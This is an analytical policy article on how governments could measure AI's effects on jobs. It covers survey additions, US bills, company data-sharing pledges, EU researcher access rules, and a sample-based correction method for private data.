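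Goldschlag and Manning disagree about the monthly survey of job openings, hires and layoffs. Goldschlag would use it to ask firms whether they use AI, and perhaps how many hires and departures AI caused. Manning would give the survey low priority, mainly because questions about occupations and pay would burden employers and could reduce response rates. Goldschlag agrees that the survey shouldn't ask about occupations.

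A simple question about AI use seems worth adding to the survey, because it would allow monthly comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't. Asking businesses to report layoffs caused by AI is less promising. Only 7,000–8,000 businesses complete the survey each month. If 2% of 8,000 reported such a layoff, the national estimate would depend on 160 businesses' opinions about why they laid people off. Goldschlag accepts that these opinions will become less reliable as the effects of AI become harder to separate from other changes.

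GovAI's plan would also have the Hub obtain data from payroll companies such as ADP, while Goldschlag argues that adding occupations to the government's wage records would make this unnecessary. That is probably true for studying changes over a year or more, but early warning would still require payroll company data, since ADP's weekly series appears within weeks and the wage records take months.

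The table compares the main proposals by what they would require. Some of the entries are judgements, because nobody has published full costs.

| Proposal | Main cost | Delay once running | Who must agree | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions in the CPS | Longer interviews | Weeks | BLS, Census Bureau, White House budget office | Who uses AI, and their work and pay |
| A larger CPS sample | Many more interviews | Weeks | Congress, for the money | Smaller changes in employment |
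| Occupations in wage records | Reporting by employers, or coding tax returns | About nine months | States and Congress, or the tax authority | Which jobs shrink, and where |
| Firms' AI answers joined to wage records | Staff time | About nine months | Census Bureau, probably states | Jobs and pay at firms that use AI |
| AI use in the job openings survey | One or two questions | One to two months | BLS, White House budget office | Hiring and layoffs at firms that use AI |

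Other additions are under way but will take longer. The Census Bureau planned to ask about AI spending in the 2025 edition of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. As of mid-2026 it had published only the 2023 edition, so at the same pace the answers may not appear until 2028. They could show whether firms that spend heavily on AI differ from those with a few chatbot subscriptions, though the technology will have changed by then.

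### Bills in Congress

In a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress called on the BLS to track AI's effects, including "job loss, creation, and displacement". In March 2026, nine senators from both parties asked the Labor Department, the BLS and the Census Bureau to add AI questions to the CPS, the job openings survey and the longitudinal survey, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Push for Better Data as AI’s Workforce Impact Comes into Focus* (2026).

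Congress could strengthen data collection by law, which would be harder to ignore than a letter. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, supports it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys and require the Research Hub by law. The Labor Department would also have to track workers moving between jobs affected by AI, and could hire AI specialists. Companies could choose whether to share data on their AI use but would have to disclose if AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

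The layoff rule would give the government a more complete source than the announcements that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts, though it too would miss firms that stopped hiring instead of laying people off. A company could also avoid reporting cuts as AI-related by attributing them to "restructuring", and the government would have trouble proving otherwise.

At a Senate hearing on the bill in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center recommended joining business surveys to hiring and wage records, as Goldschlag does. She also wanted wage records to include occupations, and a faster measure of people starting one-person businesses. The faster measure would fill a gap left by most of the other proposals, because a freelance designer who loses clients to AI has no employer to report it.

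A second bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, comes from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Economic Innovation Group cites it and the PREPARE Act as evidence of broad support for better measurement, and Goldschlag reports that both would bring the work together in the Research Hub. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce either bill if it hasn't passed by then.

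Progress on wage records may come through the budget instead. A House committee's draft for the 2027 fiscal year recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards for states that collect occupations and other details. The standards would make records easier to combine but would not require any state to collect the data.

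## How could company data become a public resource?

Better surveys and wage records would show who uses AI and what happens to their jobs, but often after a delay and with little detail about what people use AI for. Companies already have much of that information. So far governments have mostly asked or negotiated for it, though a few laws and bills would require companies to hand some of it over.

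### The New Delhi pledge

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, eleven companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to publish data on AI use. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, the Canadian company Cohere, and four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the list.

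Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies are to publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data" by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. "Taxonomized" means sorted into categories, such as tasks. The companies can publish directly or contribute to an international effort. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) gives the fullest account of the wording. The commitments are voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

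The wording, as reported, sets no frequency, minimum detail or common categories, so a single chart could satisfy it. One stated aim is to allow comparison over time, which requires at least two releases. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary scheme in which AI developers describe their own practices.

The deadline hasn't passed, so nobody has broken the promise yet. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI already publish figures that would meet it, but Anthropic and Microsoft did so before the summit, and OpenAI launched Signals in the same month. OpenAI has since added to its series, including *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The other eight signatories don't appear to publish anything comparable regularly, so the pledge could make the most difference for them. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Claude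 through their cloud services, and Anthropic's index leaves out that usage.

Even if all eleven publish, the figures may not be comparable. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated AI exposure for 141 countries and compared it with the three existing sets of usage figures. An exposure score 0.10 higher, a bit less than half the gap between Burundi and Luxembourg, was associated with 12 times as much Claude use per person and an adoption rate 19 percentage points higher on Microsoft's measure. OpenAI publishes only country rankings, so the ChatGPT comparison could show only that more exposed countries tended to rank higher. All three sets tend to show more use in more exposed countries, which is reassuring, but nobody could average them into one estimate of a country's AI use.

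### The Labor Department's agreements

In August 2026 acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling told Axios that his department had signed memorandums of understanding with "a lot of these tech companies". Such memorandums record what both sides intend to do, and courts often can't enforce them.

| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Which companies? | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, among others |
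| What about? | How businesses use AI, and where the companies expect adoption to go |
| What for? | To supplement official statistics; Sonderling promised to publish the findings |
| Which data, and how often? | No details |
| Who receives them, BLS statisticians or the department's policy staff? | No details |
| Can a company review the findings or withdraw? | No details |

Who receives the data matters because federal law restricts agencies like the BLS from using data they collect for statistics for any other purpose, and policy staff may not be under the same restriction. The companies' expectations should also be treated differently from their records, because a company that sells AI is partly predicting its own sales when it forecasts AI adoption.

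All four companies are also founding partners of the AI Workforce Research Hub. According to the Department of Labor, the partners have committed to sharing "data and insights", but a company could share insights without handing over any data. Some of the less prominent partners might be more useful than the AI companies. Mastercard processes payments, Randstad places temporary workers, and PepsiCo could compare its use of AI with its staff records, though only for one employer.

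The Federal Reserve is also looking for new sources. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, has questioned whether traditional statistics can keep up with a changing economy, and in the summer of 2026 he launched a task force to explore more timely data. The Fed can require banks to report to it, but not payroll firms or AI companies, so it will probably have to buy or negotiate for the data the task force recommends. A paid contract with a notice period would be safer than an informal arrangement, which gave the Fed little protection when ADP withdrew in 2025.

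### A common unit of AI use

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index, which it credits to the policy group SeedAI. AI providers already count the tokens their models process, usually because they charge by the token. Under the proposal, they would convert all use, including image generation, into a standard unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent. They would label this use by each client's industry and location, and send only totals to the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards, could define the unit and the privacy rules.

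Statisticians would combine these totals with surveys, including the Census Bureau's BTOS and Gallup's quarterly questions about AI at work. They could then update the index as new data came in, as the Atlanta Fed does with its running estimate of GDP. The article discloses that its corresponding author works partly for Gallup.

Keeping the unit constant would be difficult. Suppose a law firm reviews 1,000 contracts a year. Its old model used 5 million tokens a year, and its new one uses 20 million because it reasons at greater length before answering. The firm's AI use would appear to have quadrupled, although it reviewed the same number of contracts. The standards agency could adjust the conversion rate for each new generation of models, but someone would have to decide how much of the extra computing to count as additional service. Statisticians have a similar problem measuring computer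 prices as computers get faster.

The industry labels could also mislead. If a California software company sells a contract-review tool to Ohio lawyers, the software company buys the tokens, so the index would record AI use by California's software industry. Firms that run freely available models on their own computers would not appear. The index would probably work best as a warning. Brookings suggests that a surge in AI use in legal services, for example, might signal changing demand for lawyers, but researchers would need other data to tell whether jobs were disappearing.

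Brookings also wants the national accounts to record AI investment separately and the American Time Use Survey to measure the time AI saves at home. The survey would cover unpaid work, which payroll records can't. But neither a standard unit nor new accounts would require AI companies to report anything.

### Making companies report

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, how many they were retraining and how many positions they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results and could extend the requirement to some private companies. The bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026.

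The number of unfilled positions would be the most valuable of these figures because it would capture reduced hiring, but it would also be the least reliable. A company has no record of a job it never thought of creating, and managers can disagree about whether a post stayed empty because of AI.

New York State has tried a milder version. Since March 2025 it has asked employers filing mass-layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts. According to press reports in early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices and none had said yes. Employers across the country publicly attributed tens of thousands of job cuts to AI in 2025, so a count of zero is hard to believe. Some companies may see a benefit in mentioning AI to investors but not to a labour regulator. Lawmakers would probably get better answers by requiring companies to report facts they already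 record, such as headcount by occupation and spending on AI, and leaving researchers to work out the cause.

Compulsory reporting is normal in business statistics. US firms chosen for the Annual Business Survey must answer by law, although the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is voluntary. A 2017 law gave Britain's statistics authority the power to demand data from larger companies. Governments could similarly require AI providers to report, for instance, how many business customers they have in each industry.

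#### Article 40 in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that the companies don't publish.

Researchers apply through a national regulator instead of asking the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. This takes away the company's power to choose the researchers,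 which OpenAI and Anthropic had in their own research programmes.

The clearest early results concern a simpler right in the same article, the right to access information already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine came more than two years after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms, so a legal right doesn't guarantee quick access.

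The Act only partly covers AI chatbots. It applies to AI features inside a designated platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had deployed Grok. ChatGPT could be designated through its search function, for which OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025. The Commission has considered this, but a designation limited to search might leave out most conversations.

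The research must also concern what the Act calls systemic risks, which include harm to mental health, children and elections. The list doesn't mention job losses. If the Commission designated ChatGPT, researchers might be able to use Article 40 to check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress, but they would have much more trouble using it to study hiring.

### A trusted intermediary

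Even if AI companies had to report how many customers they have, adding up their separate reports could overstate how many firms pay for AI, because some firms may pay more than one company. Suppose that 100 of the 500 firms in a town pay OpenAI, 60 pay Anthropic and 40 pay Google. If no firm pays more than one of them, 200 firms pay for AI, or 40%. If all of Anthropic's and Google's clients also pay OpenAI, the total is 100, or 20%. The companies could find the true total by comparing customer lists, but competitors have good reasons not to. An intermediary that all three trusted could match the lists, publish the total and delete the names.

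Europe has done something similar with holiday rentals. In 2020 Airbnb, Booking, Expedia and Tripadvisor agreed to send data on stays to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which published combined totals for regions and cities. The arrangement was voluntary, but since May 2026 an EU regulation has required rental platforms to share data with public authorities.

In the United States, the Census Bureau would be the obvious intermediary for data on business customers. It already has a register of American firms to match the customers against, and it could link the matches to wage records, which no private body could do. Outside researchers could work with the results in its secure data centres. But few people would want a government agency to hold their chats about suicide, so an independent research body with vetted clinicians seems better for conversation data. That body would need funding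 that didn't come from the companies it was checking.

### How a small sample can correct a large private measure

An intermediary would still have skewed records, because AI companies and payment firms have data only on their own customers. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) reviews a method that uses a small random sample to correct errors like this. The paper discusses the method mainly for AI models that label texts and images, but the same reasoning applies to predictions about firms.

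Statisticians would first use the private records to predict AI use for every firm in the business register, including firms that aren't customers of any supplier. They would then choose some firms at random and find out carefully whether each one really used AI. The corrected figure is:

average prediction for all firms + average of (truth − prediction) in the sample

If the predictions average 30% across the register, and in the sample they average 29% when the truth is 22%, the estimate is:

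30% + (22% − 29%) = 23%

The estimate is 23% rather than 22% because the sampled firms had slightly lower predictions than firms in general. The sample probably included slightly too few AI users by chance, and the method adjusts for that.

The predictions don't have to be accurate. Bad predictions leave the estimate unbiased but make it less precise. Dell and Rambachan give a formula for how many interviews a corrected sample is worth. When the register is much larger than the sample, it simplifies to:

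equivalent interviews = actual interviews ÷ (1 − correlation²)

The correlation is between the predictions and the truth. With 1,000 actual interviews, the results are:

| Correlation | Equivalent number of interviews |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,070 |
| 0.50 | 1,330 |
| 0.80 | 2,780 |
| 0.95 | 10,260 |

Sharing only totals may therefore add little to a survey. If 20% of firms use AI and the rate varies across industries with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, predictions based on a firm's industry have a correlation of only about 0.25 with its actual AI use. Industry totals would then add the equivalent of about 70 interviews to a sample of 1,000. To gain much more, the intermediary would need records on individual firms, even if it published only totals.

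With 1,000 interviews and a correlation of 0.8, the estimate of 23% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred high-quality checks are often enough for a yes-or-no question when the predictions are reasonably good. With 200 interviews, the margin would be about 3.4 points. That is precise enough for a national figure, but estimating 20 industries separately with the same precision would take about 20 times as many interviews.

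#### When the correction works

The sample has to be random, and every firm needs a known chance of selection. If statisticians checked only Ramp's clients, they would learn how wrong the predictions were for those clients but nothing reliable about other firms. They also have to make the predictions without using the sampled firms' answers, or the errors in the sample would look smaller than they are elsewhere.

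Non-response can undo the randomness. Suppose that firms using AI are keener to answer, so that among firms that reply, true use is 27% and the predictions still average 29%. The estimate would then be 28%:

30% + (27% − 29%) = 28%

The BTOS has such a low response rate that it would be a risky basis for the correction unless statisticians could adjust for differences between firms that reply and firms that don't. The money would probably be better spent on repeated calls and visits to 1,000 firms than on collecting 100,000 easy replies.

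The sample treated as the "truth" also has to be accurate. Dell and Rambachan warn that a sample with arbitrary errors can't correct arbitrary errors in predictions. Some BTOS respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, so interviewers might have to speak to several people at each firm and apply the same definition of AI use every time.

The correction also has to be recent. If firms cancel separate AI subscriptions and use the AI bundled with their office software, payment records will show AI use falling even if actual use stays the same. A sample from January couldn't correct for that switch in June, so statisticians would have to repeat the sample, perhaps every quarter.

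#### Checking the labels on conversations

The same method could correct the classifiers that AI companies use to label conversations. Asking a second AI model to check the labels would not be enough, because leading models have similar designs and training data and tend to make the same mistakes. Small changes in a model's instructions can also change its labels. Dell and Rambachan cite a study that repeated labelling tasks from 21 published papers and found that a handful of rewordings could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

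Measuring rare events requires a larger or better-targeted sample. Suppose a classifier flags 1.2 million of 800 million users as possibly planning suicide. Clinicians review 1,000 of the flagged users and find that a third are real cases, which implies 400,000 among all flagged users. They also review 10,000 users whom the classifier didn't flag and find five real cases. Each of those 10,000 users represents about 80,000 others, so the five cases imply another 400,000, for an estimated total of 800,000. If the clinicians had by chance found ten cases instead of five, the estimate would have been 1.2 million.

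Dell and Rambachan propose selecting cases for review with known probabilities, set higher for cases that are hard to classify, and weighting the results accordingly. For example, clinicians could read many conversations that nearly triggered the classifier and only a few about recipes.

### Objections to sharing

Customers have not agreed to let a government count their AI use. But the intermediary would need only customer names and amounts of use to estimate how many businesses use AI. Reading conversations is much more intrusive, so it should be limited to a sample just large enough to measure the classifier's errors.

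Companies could reasonably worry about trade secrets, and deleting company names from the data doesn't always protect them. If only two AI companies serve hospitals in a state and the intermediary publishes their combined sales as $100 million, the company that sold $70 million knows that its rival sold $30 million. Statistical agencies deal with this by merging or withholding such figures. AI has few large sellers, so they might have to withhold a lot.

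Cryptography can keep each company's figures secret even from the intermediary. In Boston, more than 100 employers have contributed pay data to a study of the gender wage gap without revealing their own numbers to anyone. In a simplified version for AI, one company has 40 customers and splits the number into 65 and −25. Another has 60 and splits it into 12 and 48. Each sends its first number to one computer and its second to another:

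First computer: 65 + 12 = 77

Second computer: −25 + 48 = 23

Total: 77 + 23 = 100

Neither computer can work out how many customers either company has, but this also makes mistakes hard to spot. If the first company typed 400 instead of 40, the total would be wrong and no statistician could see why.

The cost should be modest for AI providers that already measure use for billing, and a law could exempt small providers. A careful public sample would cost more per interview than an online survey, but at an assumed $500 each, 1,000 interviews would cost $500,000, less than 0.1% of the BLS's 2025 budget. Matching company names to the business register would probably take more staff time.

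Companies might also try to manipulate the result. The correction offers some protection, because exaggerating AI use by the same amount everywhere has no effect. If a supplier added 10 points to every prediction, the estimate would still be:

40% + (22% − 39%) = 23%

But if the supplier knew which firms were in the sample, it could leave the predictions for those firms unchanged and exaggerate the rest, and the estimate would then be about 33%. The intermediary would therefore have to keep the sample secret from suppliers or make them submit their data before it chose the firms.

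Misuse by governments is harder to rule out. In 1942 the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau later gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Officials who disclose confidential statistical data now face up to five years in prison, but a future Congress could weaken that law. An intermediary can reduce the danger by collecting as little as possible and deleting customer lists once it has matched them. Without the lists, it couldn't recheck old estimates or follow the same firms over time, so how long it kept them would have to depend on how much people trusted current and future governments.
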